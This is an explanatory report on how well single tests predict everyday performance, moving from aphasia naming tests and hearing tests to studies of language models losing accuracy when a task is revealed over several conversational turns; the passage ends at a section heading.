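Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. Many people with aphasia have trouble finding words, and clinicians usually measure this by asking them to name pictures. Naming tests are quick, and the examiner knows the right answers. Connected speech is much harder to score. *An efficient, accurate and clinically-applicable index of content word fluency in Aphasia* (Alyahya, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that one minute of speech can take an hour to transcribe and analyse, and a survey in which only 5 per cent of speech therapists used samples of connected speech when they examined patients. Clinicians therefore often rely on naming scores to judge how well someone will speak.

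Several small studies have found that people who do better on naming tests also find words more easily in connected speech. *Modelling confrontation naming and discourse performance in aphasia* (Fergadiotis and Wright, 2015) describes one by Williams and Canter (1982), which found a correlation of 0.80 between the two among 40 people. Pashek and Tompkins (2002) had 20 people with mild aphasia narrate television clips with the sound off. People who named pictures better had less difficulty finding nouns, with a correlation of −0.76. Mayer and Murray (2003) asked 14 people to describe pictures and talk about set topics, and found correlations above 0.70.

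Free conversation is closer to everyday talk. In *Do picture-naming tests provide a valid assessment of lexical retrieval in conversation*, Herbert, Hickin and colleagues (2008) counted the content words and nouns that ten people used per turn, including only turns with at least one content word. Naming scores correlated with these measures at 0.67 and 0.79. But with only ten people, a correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and Herbert and colleagues asked for replication with more people. The evidence is still limited. A review summarised in ENT & Audiology News found only 11 suitable articles among 997 search results.

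The correlations are lower in a larger sample. Fergadiotis, Kapantzoglou and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling confrontation naming and discourse informativeness using structural equation modeling*, used data from 118 people who had taken three naming tests. Each person had also talked freely about their stroke and their life, described pictures and retold Cinderella. The researchers scored each speech sample by the share of words that were intelligible, accurate and relevant.

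| Naming test | Free speech | Picture description | Cinderella story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Naming Test | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Western Aphasia Battery, naming part | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Verb Naming Test | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Each score reflects a person's ability, but also chance and the peculiarities of the task. Fergadiotis and colleagues therefore estimated what the three naming tests had in common and what the three speech samples had in common. These two underlying abilities had a correlation of 0.79, so naming ability accounted for about 63 per cent of the variation in the ability to convey information. The 2015 study, which included 98 of the same people but used only the Cinderella story for this comparison, had found a correlation of 0.68. Naming had a weaker correlation, −0.52, with how often people said a wrong word.

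The high correlation between abilities is consistent with the lower correlations between scores, because the scores measure those abilities imperfectly. In the 2018 model, the Boston Naming Test correlates at 0.91 with underlying naming ability, and the free-speech score correlates at 0.59 with the underlying ability to convey information. The two abilities correlate at 0.79, so the expected correlation between the scores is 0.91 × 0.79 × 0.59 = 0.42, close to the observed 0.40. A clinician has only a patient's scores, so the lower figure is the relevant one for prediction. Fergadiotis and colleagues warn that generalising directly from naming to connected speech may not be justified, especially for an individual.

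Their model also implies that naming pictures is a better guide to how informatively someone speaks than a sample of their free speech. Each naming test shares 45 to 52 per cent of its variation with the ability to convey information, while the free-speech sample shares only 35 per cent. But the researchers defined this ability as whatever the three speech samples had in common, and two of the three involved telling stories from pictures. Some of the variation in free speech that they attribute to noise may therefore be real skill at unscripted talk. All three samples were also monologues, so the result may not apply to conversation.

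How well people name things can differ from how well they speak, for several reasons. The words already spoken may help the next one come to mind, and a speaker who can't find a word can describe the thing instead. Someone who can't think of "umbrella" might say "the thing for the rain", which would be wrong on a naming test but clear to a listener. Some people with aphasia are much better than others at describing what they can't name. Alyahya and colleagues mention a study in which people with mild aphasia had more trouble finding words in single-word tasks than in stories, so a naming score can also underestimate how well someone finds words when telling a story.

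A test that involves connected speech seems to predict better than a test of single words. Alyahya and colleagues asked 46 people to describe a picture and to tell a story from eight cartoons, and counted the different words they used in each task. The story count correlated at 0.43 to 0.58 with scores on three naming tests, and at 0.79 with the picture description count. Adding naming scores to the description count did not significantly improve the prediction. Part of this advantage may come from the measure, since a talkative person will use more different words in both tasks, but talking more doesn't raise a naming score.

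Conversation also requires understanding the other person, which naming tests don't measure. *How object naming dissociates from repetition and comprehension impairments* (2026) reports that, in a large group of people with long-term aphasia after a stroke, naming tests alone missed about 37 per cent of those who had trouble repeating or understanding speech.

### What a correlation of 0.5 allows

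Most of the correlations from the larger samples are around 0.5. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it explains, so a correlation of 0.5 explains 25 per cent of the variation in people's speech.

Suppose a naming test and a measure of conversation both have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The best prediction of a person's conversation score is:

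predicted score = 50 + 0.5 × (test score − 50)

Someone who scores 70 on the test has a predicted conversation score of 60. Actual scores vary around this prediction with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.25), or about 8.7. If the scores follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of people who score 70 on the test will score between 43 and 77 in conversation, and about one in eight will score below average. Without the test, the predicted range would be 30 to 70, so the test moves the range upwards but makes it only 13 per cent narrower.

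Predictions for groups are much more precise because individual differences largely cancel out. If 100 people all score 70 on the test, their average conversation score will probably be within two points of 60. Predictions about which of two people will do better in conversation fall in between. In a random pair, the person with the higher test score will do better about two-thirds of the time, whereas guessing would be right half the time.

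The correlation also depends on who takes the test. Suppose a clinic sees only people with fairly similar naming scores, so the standard deviation falls from 10 to 5. Each extra point on the test still predicts half a point more in conversation, and everything else that affects conversation varies as much as before.

| | Everyone | People with similar test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of test scores | 10 | 5 |
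| Conversation variance due to the test | 25 | 6.25 |
| Other conversation variance | 75 | 75 |
| Correlation | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Variance explained | 25% | 8% |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 67% | 59% |

This effect, called range restriction, could explain a result in Mayer and Murray's study of seven people with mild aphasia and seven with moderate aphasia. Alyahya and colleagues note that the correlations were no longer significant within each group. But with seven people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant, so the small group size alone could explain the loss of significance.

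Employers have a similar problem, because they can measure job performance only among the people they hired. Researchers often adjust the correlation between test scores and job performance upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. Sackett (2021) argues that many earlier adjustments were too large, and more cautious ones give correlations that are 0.10 to 0.20 lower. Range restriction can also lower correlations across language models, especially when researchers compare only the best ones.

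### Hearing tests and everyday listening

In a clinical speech test, people repeat words or sentences they hear in quiet or in noise. Because these tests sound unlike everyday life, many researchers have tried to give them more "ecological validity". According to *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, psychologists apply this term to stimuli, tasks, settings and results, often without a clear definition. *Acoustic Realism of Clinical Speech-in-Noise Testing* separates two of its meanings. Realism is how closely a test resembles natural situations, and external validity is how well its results correspond to performance in those situations.

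A more realistic speech test doesn't necessarily predict everyday hearing better. *Precision Audiometry and Ecological Validity* compared several speech tests with cochlear implant users' answers to a questionnaire about their own hearing. The highest correlation, 0.57, came from single-syllable words in quiet, although researchers widely assume that sentences are more representative of communication. Fluctuating noise gave a higher correlation than steady noise, but a more spatial arrangement of the sound did not improve it further.

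Questionnaires like this one depend on memory. Jorgensen, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Matching laboratory and real-world listening environments with ecological momentary assessment improves prediction*, instead asked people about their listening as it happened. In a sound booth, 51 young adults with normal hearing repeated sentences while the researchers adjusted the speech level to find where each person got half of them right. The background was either steady noise or a recording from a church, a café, a dinner party or a food court. For the next week, the participants' phones prompted them eight times a day to report what they were listening to and rate from 0 to 10 how well they understood it. The researchers matched these reports to the recordings by type of noise, so a "café" was anywhere with both speech and machine noise in the background. Only 296 reports, about one in seven,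 met their criteria.

The test in steady noise, the closest to a standard clinical test, did not significantly predict who would understand speech better in daily life. The correlation was −0.23, which is in the expected direction because a higher test score meant worse hearing. Tests in realistic noise predicted the ratings only when the type of noise matched. An improvement of one decibel on a matched test went with a rating 0.18 points higher, but the statistical model's predictors together explained only 1.1 per cent of the variation in ratings.

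The tests did better at predicting which places would be difficult. On average, the church was the easiest of the four backgrounds, followed by the café, the dinner party and the food court, both in the booth and in daily life. The correlation between a person's test results and ratings across backgrounds averaged −0.36, but many people had rated only two backgrounds, and a correlation between two pairs of numbers can only be 1 or −1. This average compares places for the same person, so it doesn't show that the tests can pick out the people who struggle most.

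The narrow range of participants and ratings probably contributed to the weak results. Everyone in the study was young and had normal hearing, and the average rating in each type of noise was between 7 and 9. A group that included people with hearing loss would vary more, and the same tests might predict that group's experiences better. The ratings are also self-reports, and the researchers don't know how accurately they reflect daily life.

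Hearing tests can also badly misjudge how well people will understand speech in everyday life. *Speech comprehension in noise* describes a test with speech from the front and steady noise from the side, which is ideal for a beamformer, a system of microphones that favours sound from one direction. Most of the cochlear implant users understood speech better than people with normal hearing. Since people with implants are known to struggle in noisy places, the test clearly overstated how well they would manage there.

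### What people can do and what they usually do

In both naming and hearing tests, people know they are being tested and try to do well, but they may not try as hard in everyday life. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that their participants' motivation was steadier in the laboratory, where they were paid and had to respond every time, than in daily life, where effort may depend on how much a conversation matters. A person at a noisy party can also stop listening or leave.

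Personnel psychologists distinguish maximum performance (how well people can do at their best) from typical performance (how well they do from day to day). *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) traces the distinction to Lee Cronbach, who wrote that tests of typical performance investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) applied it to performance at work. Performance is maximum when people know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and need to keep up the effort only for a short time.

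A study of supermarket cashiers compared how well they worked when they knew they were being measured with how well they worked when they didn't. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, report that the two were only slightly correlated. A later meta-analysis of typical and maximum job performance estimated the correlation at 0.42, which means that one accounts for about 18 per cent of the variance in the other. Sackett cautioned in 2007 that few of the studies then available had measured the size of this relation directly. Field studies often measured the two kinds of performance in different ways or at different times, and laboratory studies were too short to show how people work over months.

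Motivation explains at least part of the difference. In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson (2007) asked 138 people to look up product prices on two retailers' websites for an hour and a half, a task designed to be tiring. Participants put in more effort under maximum conditions than under typical ones. Under maximum conditions, their knowledge and skill also predicted their performance better, and differences in their effort predicted it less well.

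Klehe and Latham found a similar pattern among 167 business students, whose classmates rated their teamwork under ordinary conditions and during a five-day period of maximum performance. Ability predicted both ratings, but motivation predicted only the rating under ordinary conditions. Only 79 students completed the interviews that measured motivation, so the evidence on it is more limited.

Job applicants do their best on a short hiring test, while supervisors judge their ordinary work over months. Cascio and Aguinis suggest that this difference may help explain why hiring tests rarely account for more than 25 per cent of the variation in job performance. Similarly, a person with aphasia might find a difficult word when an examiner is waiting for it but settle for a vaguer one at a family dinner. A longer naming test would measure that person's best performance more accurately, but it wouldn't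 show how often they make that effort in everyday talk.

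## How much do language models lose when a task is spread over several turns?

In the best-known experiment on this question, language models scored an average of 39 per cent lower when the user revealed a task over several messages instead of one. Newer models lose less on some tasks, but they still do much worse when the user changes the request partway through. A single-turn score therefore usually overestimates a model's score in these conversations, by an amount that depends on the task.

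Researchers can measure this loss more cleanly than the gap between a naming test and everyday talk, because they can give a language model the same problem in one message or split across six and mark both answers the same way.

### One problem in three forms

Laban and colleagues first published their paper in May 2025, and it won a best paper award at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They tested 15 models from eight developers on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, turning requests into commands for other software, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. For each task, they took 90 to 120 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into short pieces called shards.

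In one maths problem, Andrew makes 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, and the task is to find their total calories. A normal roll has 600 calories, a normal muffin has 450, and each mini version has a third as many. The rolls have 200 × 200 = 40,000 calories and the muffins have 300 × 150 = 45,000, for a total of 85,000.

In the FULL condition, the model gets the original problem in one prompt. In CONCAT, it gets the six shards of the problem as a list, again in one prompt. In SHARDED, it gets one shard at a time and replies after each.

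Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user in SHARDED. It had the whole problem and instructions to write short messages, each revealing at most one shard, whichever best fitted the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or no shards remained. Only the best answer counted, which favours SHARDED because a single-turn prompt allows just one attempt. Laban and colleagues ran each problem ten times per model and condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

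In one SHARDED run, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, first received only the request for the total. It made up four pastries, including a chocolate croissant, and estimated their calories. When the user mentioned the cinnamon rolls, it guessed 85 calories for each. When the user said that mini pastries have a third of the usual calories, it applied this to the invented croissant. After the last two messages, it correctly calculated 40,000 for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but gave 45,000 as the answer instead of adding the two.

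The same model averaged 64 out of 100 on maths in FULL, 63 in CONCAT and 37 in SHARDED. Splitting a problem also changes its wording, but if the new wording had lost information or confused the model, the CONCAT score would have fallen too. Across all models and tasks, CONCAT scores were about 95 per cent of FULL scores, so rewording can explain only a small part of the loss.

That 95 per cent is partly a result of selection, because Laban and colleagues discarded problems on which CONCAT scores fell below 80 per cent of FULL scores. This makes the control stronger, because it removes the problems that rewording had damaged. The simulated user also rephrased the shards slightly during each conversation, and CONCAT doesn't test the effect of that. But when the researchers read a sample of the conversations, they found that errors by the simulated user or the marking software had spoiled only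 about 2 per cent of them.

### The size of the loss

The table gives the average published scores across the models. Two models are missing from the summary task because they couldn't take in enough text.

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Loss from FULL to SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 | 30% |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 | 59% |
| Software commands | 90 | 89 | 51 | 44% |
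| Maths | 87 | 86 | 60 | 31% |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 | 32% |
| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 | 36% |
| Average | 66 | 63 | 39 | 39% |

The 39 per cent in the last row is the average of the models' own percentage losses, so it differs slightly from the loss calculated from the two average scores. The study's introduction gives 90 per cent for single-turn prompts and 65 per cent for conversations, which don't match these averages.

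Scores fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task and barely changed in the other. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, lost about as much as the other models.

A developer couldn't estimate multi-turn scores by reducing every single-turn score by 39 per cent, because that would be too much for Python and far too little for database queries. The loss also varies between models on the same task. Cohere's Command A and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 98 on software commands in FULL, but 72 and 36 respectively in SHARDED.

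### Good runs and bad runs

An average can fall because a model can no longer solve certain problems, or because it solves them less consistently. Laban and colleagues used three measures to separate these possibilities. If *S*<sub>i</sub> is the score in run *i* and there are *N* runs of a problem, then:

mean performance *P* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *S*<sub>i</sub>

aptitude *A* = 90th percentile of the scores

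unreliability *U* = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude describes how well the model does in a good run, and unreliability describes the gap between good and bad runs. The researchers calculated both for each problem and then averaged them over problems. Two of their invented examples, each with ten problems and ten runs per problem, have the same mean:

| Results | *P* | *A* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
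| Six problems always right, four always wrong | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Nine problems right in six or seven runs, one always wrong | 60 | 90 | 90 |

A user who got a wrong answer would gain nothing by trying again in the first case, but would often succeed in the second.

The real results were closer to the second case. Average aptitude fell from about 76 in FULL to 65 in SHARDED (about 15 per cent), while unreliability rose from about 24 to 50 (112 per cent). For GPT-4.1, one of the most reliable models in FULL, the score on a good run fell from 82 to 71 and the score on a bad run fell from 68 to 24.

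Aptitude resembles the maximum performance that personnel psychologists measure, except that a model's results vary between runs by chance, while a worker's performance varies from day to day partly because of effort.

A lower chance of solving each problem could explain the rise in unreliability, without conversation adding a new kind of randomness. Answers in four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong, so a model that solves a problem in just two runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 on it. If its chance of solving every problem fell from 95 to 60 per cent, its aptitude would hardly change but its unreliability would rise steeply. The safer conclusion is that models fail some of the time on many problems, rather than losing the ability to solve a particular few.

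### Fewer turns, less randomness and reminders

Revealing one small detail at a time may seem unfair, so Laban and colleagues also tried larger pieces. They took 31 instructions, each split into eight shards, and merged the shards to make versions with one to eight messages. GPT-4o scored 100 in a good run and 81 in a bad one with one message, 87 and 38 with two, and 90 and 19 with eight. More than half of the fall in bad runs therefore occurred between one message and two. These instructions were more complex than most in the main experiment, so splitting an ordinary request into two messages might do less harm.

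Making replies less random reduced unreliability much less in SHARDED than in FULL. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the software picks the most likely token. In FULL, lowering GPT-4o's temperature from one to zero cut its unreliability from about 18 to 3. In SHARDED, lowering the temperature of both GPT-4o and the simulated user cut it only from 41 to 30. Even at zero, rounding differences in the computer can occasionally change a token, and in a conversation one early change can affect every later message.

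The researchers also tested two kinds of reminder. In SNOWBALL, the user repeats all the earlier details with each new one. In RECAP, the user ends an ordinary SHARDED conversation with an extra message, calling the earlier answers incorrect, listing every detail and asking the model to try again. The scores are averages over the four tasks with right or wrong answers.

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
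|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

RECAP recovered roughly half of the loss, although real users can't easily do the same because they don't know in advance which message will be the last. The final message in RECAP contains every detail in the CONCAT prompt, so a model that had only lost track of earlier details should do about as well as in CONCAT. Both models scored at least 14 points lower in RECAP, even with an extra attempt, so something in the earlier conversation was still lowering their scores after the user had repeated everything.

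### What goes wrong during the conversation

Laban and colleagues propose four causes, one of which is that models answer too soon. In the Python and maths tasks, conversations averaged 31 points when the first answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it came in the last fifth. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of waiting, because a correct answer ended the conversation. A correct first answer therefore always fell in the last fifth, however few turns had passed.

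Another proposed cause is that models add to their earlier wrong answers instead of starting again. Correct Python functions were 27 per cent longer on average in SHARDED than in FULL, and correct database queries were 14 per cent longer. The extra length is what one would expect if models were patching old answers.

Models also seem to neglect the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at every turn, and the models cited the documents they used. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20 per cent of citations were to documents from that turn and 13 per cent to documents from the first, but the second and third turns accounted for only 8 per cent each.

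The last proposed cause is long replies, which contain more guesses that can mislead the model later. On five of the six tasks, all except software commands, scores were 10 to 50 per cent higher in the conversations with the shortest replies than in those with the longest.

These are patterns in finished conversations, so they can't show that waiting longer or writing less would have prevented the failures. A hard problem might cause both a long reply and a wrong answer, though comparing repeated runs of the same problem reduces this risk. In one direct test, the researchers told GPT-4o that the user might leave out details and that it could ask for them. Its average score rose only from 59.1 to 60.2, but the hint may not have made it wait much more often.

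Spreading a task over several turns is not enough on its own to cause a loss. In a further test, the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time and asked for an English translation of everything so far. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse than when they had the whole document at once. This helps to explain which tasks suffer, because each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing the earlier part, whereas a new detail in a maths problem can change the whole answer.

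### How far the experiment applies

Laban and colleagues describe their experiment as a controlled stress test, not a direct measurement of how models behave with real people. The simulated user follows a narrow script. It states the main aim first, then adds details until it has supplied everything. Real people misunderstand words, lose patience or want things that no model can do, so the researchers expect losses with real users to be larger.

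The simulation could also overstate the loss. The simulated user seldom objected when a model made a false assumption, but a real person who saw a croissant wrongly included in a calorie count would probably point out the mistake. Many people also put the whole request in their first message.

The six main tasks all have answers that researchers can check against a reference, so the experiment doesn't show whether models have the same trouble with creative writing. The main experiment used only text conversations in English.

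### Results for newer models

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had rerun the original experiment on newer models. The loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. The Decoder describes the new loss as the gap between CONCAT and SHARDED, while the original 39 per cent is between FULL and SHARDED. CONCAT scores were slightly lower than FULL scores, so the improvement may be a little smaller than it looks.

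Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found a loss in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, where they used the four tasks with right or wrong answers and revealed the details in a more logical order. GPT-5.2's score fell from about 91 to 48.5, and that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 94.7 to 60.8. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found a loss in all five models it tested, though the size of the loss varied widely between tasks and models.

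Losses were smaller when the model only had to find a fact. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on 750 questions that require several linked facts, scoring answers by how many words matched the correct answer. When the questions were spread over several turns, scores fell by 17 per cent if the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, and by 11.7 per cent if they could use documents found by search software. With the documents, unreliability rose by 47 per cent.

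With some search methods, much of the loss appeared as soon as Handa and Azad reworded the question, because the new wording changed which documents the software found. The original experiment didn't have this problem. Rewording may therefore harm a system that has to look up information, while being mostly harmless to a model that already has all of it.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), which shares two authors with the original study, separately tests conversations in which the user reveals details late, changes details she gave earlier or switches to a related task. For example, someone might ask for a restaurant in New York, change the location to Brooklyn, then ask the model to book a table. Every conversation ends with the original test problem, so the original marking still works. The table gives the percentage of problems that GPT 5.5 solved,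 with each kind of change happening twice.

| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Research by searching | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the full task at once | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Reveals details late | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Changes details | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switches task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

GPT 5.5's maths score fell by only three points when details came late, but by more than eleven when it switched tasks. Late details lowered the research score by 19 points. The software scores come from only 50 problems, so the difference between 86 and 80 is three problems.

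GPT 5.5 lost little on maths, whereas GPT-5.2 lost 25 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment. GPT 5.5 may be better at conversation, but its test was also milder. The user held back only two details and introduced them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which make clear that the earlier request was incomplete.

Once the user did all three things, all nine models that Tack and colleagues tested scored lower on maths, with the average falling from about 97 per cent to 79. Some of the losses on other tasks came partly from the limits of the test. GPT 5.1 fell from 72 per cent to zero on fixing software because it often used up the 100 tool calls it was allowed per turn. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these experiments, and their losses may differ.

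### Do models misunderstand the user?

Liu and colleagues argue that models keep the ability to do the task but misjudge what the user wants. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model that lacks details tends to guess what a typical user would want rather than ask. If the user's next message adds a detail without objecting to the guess, the model may treat the guess as confirmed.

They divide success into two parts, working out the request and carrying it out. If *C* is the conversation, *R* the reply and *I* a request the user might have in mind, then:

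*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ<sub>I</sub> *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*)

GPT-5.2 solved about 91 per cent of the problems when the request was clear and 48.5 per cent in conversation. If a wrong guess about the request never leads to a correct answer, the model would have worked out the right request about 53 per cent of the time (0.485 / 0.91 ≈ 0.53).

To test this idea, Liu and colleagues added a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the tested model to answer. Another model wrote the mediator's rules after comparing failed conversations with the original prompts. The researchers used five problems from each task for this comparison, then removed those problems from the test.

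With the mediator, GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5 to 72.6, and the other two models also gained more than 20 points. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 53.6 to 73.9 with the mediator, but only to 54.7 with a summary of the conversation and 56.5 with a system that stored facts about the user. The same models solved many more of the problems once they had a clear request, so a lack of ability can't explain most of the loss.

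It is less clear that misunderstanding explains the rest. The mediator makes the request clearer, but it also removes the earlier conversation, including the model's wrong answers. One of its rules is to take details only from the user and ignore the model's replies. The gain could come from either change. Even with the mediator, all three models scored 13 to 18 points lower than in FULL.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because the user leaves out information that no model could recover. That is true early in a SHARDED conversation, but by the last turn the user has supplied every detail, and models do well with the same details in CONCAT. Liu and colleagues cite a constant loss of about 60 per cent across models, but 60 per cent is roughly the share of the score that models kept. The smaller losses in the rerun are another reason to doubt that the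 problem is permanent.

### When the model has the correct request

The equation above depends on the assumption that once a model knows the request, the rest of the conversation no longer affects its answer. To test this, an experiment has to supply the correct request and leave the conversation in place.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, did this with a benchmark called INTENTFLUX. Its simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements, for instance by asking for a program in one language and later choosing another. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement in the test only if following it would change the score, so a model that acts on old instructions loses points.

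Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, earned full marks on an average of 60 per cent of tasks when they received the final request directly. This fell to 36 per cent in conversations with few changes to the request and 22 per cent in those with many. Conversations with more changes were also longer, but length alone explains little of the loss. In a control with the same number of turns, the user gave the whole request at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.778 for a single turn, 0.734 in this control and 0.469 when the user changed the request.

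The most important test used Qwen3.5-122B, a model from Alibaba, and conversations with a medium number of changes.

| What the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation and another model's estimate of the current request | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the correct current request | 0.549 |
| Only the correct request, in a single turn | 0.778 |

Supplying the correct request raised the score by 0.182, so failure to work out the request explains part of the loss. It can't explain all of it, because the model still scored 0.229 below the single-turn result when it had both the correct request and the conversation. That gap is more than half of the total loss.

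This result comes from one model and from users who change their minds, a harder case than the gradual disclosure in the original experiment. But it agrees with RECAP, where repeating every detail recovered only about half of the loss. Tack and colleagues found something similar with GPT 5.5 on database queries. When the user switched tasks, restating the correct request at every turn raised the score from 65 to 75 per cent, still below the 80 per cent for a single turn.

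One possible reason for the remaining gap is that models keep using old interpretations after the user has corrected them. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes models that acknowledge a clarification and then answer based on the interpretation they should have dropped. Zhang and colleagues point out that plans and conclusions drawn from a withdrawn request can also remain in the conversation. Their test can't show whether the user's outdated messages or the model's own replies do more harm.

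Experiments that edit the conversation history suggest that a model's own earlier replies contribute to the loss. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), rebuilding the task from the user's messages alone raised scores on a set of difficult Python problems from 15.8 to 64.4 per cent. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models often do as well in real conversations without their past replies. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the multi-turn gap across 13 models by condensing the history.

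Laban and colleagues give users similar advice. When a conversation goes wrong, they suggest asking the model to gather everything the user has said into one instruction, then using that instruction to start a new conversation. This works best when the user's messages contain everything the task needs. Someone who wants the model to improve a draft it has already written needs to include the draft as well.

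## Does a single-turn score still pick the better model?

A single-turn score usually predicts which of two models will do better in conversation when they differ widely in general ability, but it is much less reliable when they are close. The average losses in the previous section don't show whether the models ranked in the same order in conversation.

### The same request with and without a conversation

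In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) built a test by adding up to seven related exchanges before each request in AlpacaEval, an existing set of requests to chatbots. In one example, the user asks about memorable game-winning plays in sport, then asks the model to describe a winning play as a commentator would. The final request makes sense on its own, so a model can answer it with or without the earlier conversation.

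GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies, and every model received the same ones, so no model had to recover from its own mistakes. The final request also included everything the models needed. This makes the test much easier than SHARDED, Laban and colleagues' test in which the user reveals a task piece by piece.

GPT-4.1 judged the replies in pairs. The first two scores in the table show how often a model's reply beat GPT-4's single-turn reply, adjusted for length. The last score shows how often the model's reply in conversation beat its own single-turn reply, so a score below 50 means the conversation made its replies worse.

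| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0 | 68.2 | 41.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2 |

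Graf and colleagues publish these scores but not the correlations between them, which are this report's own calculations. If *x* and *y* are two of the scores, and x̄ and ȳ are their means, then:

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²)

single-turn and multi-turn: *r* = 5,238.8 / √(5,432.0 × 5,125.8) = 0.99

single-turn and against itself: *r* = 333.3 / √(5,432.0 × 309.7) = 0.26

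Single-turn scores put 43 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as multi-turn scores. In the other two pairs, the models' single-turn scores were less than two points apart. Someone who chose between two of these models by single-turn score would therefore seldom get the worse one.

Single-turn scores poorly predicted which models' performance would drop most in a conversation. GPT-5 Chat had the highest single-turn score and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, but both scored 40.2 in conversation relative to their own single-turn results. The correlation was 0.26, but with only ten models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.44 to 0.76.

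The correlation of 0.99 may be slightly too high, because both scores depend on the same judge and the same reference replies. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared rankings of this kind with rankings from people's votes. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, averaged 0.48. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so the rankings agreed on about 74 per cent of pairs of models.

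### When a task has a ceiling

Laban and colleagues published scores for FULL (the whole task in one prompt) and SHARDED, so we can do the same calculation for a harsher test.

| FULL and SHARDED scores | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six tasks | 13 | 0.98 |
| Average of six tasks, without the two weakest models | 11 | 0.90 |
| Python functions | 15 | 0.97 |
| Software commands | 15 | 0.68 |
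| Software commands, without the weakest model | 14 | 0.38 |
| Software commands, models with at least 94 in FULL | 9 | 0.10 |

Models scored lower in SHARDED than in FULL, but their average scores stayed in nearly the same order. On software commands, however, one weak model, OLMo 2, accounted for much of the correlation between FULL and SHARDED scores, and there was almost no correlation among the nine models that did best in FULL. Those nine scored between 94.1 and 98.5 in FULL and between 33.3 and 72.0 in SHARDED. Command A and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost level in FULL, but in SHARDED Command A scored highest of the nine and Gemini 2.5 Pro second lowest.

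The average doesn't show such differences because models do badly on different tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best SHARDED score for table captions, 46.2, compared with 35.1 for the next model. It also had the highest FULL average and the third-highest SHARDED average, less than two points behind GPT-4.1. A company that chose it for general use would have lost little, but one that needed software commands would have done much better with Command A.

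### Why the correlations differ so much

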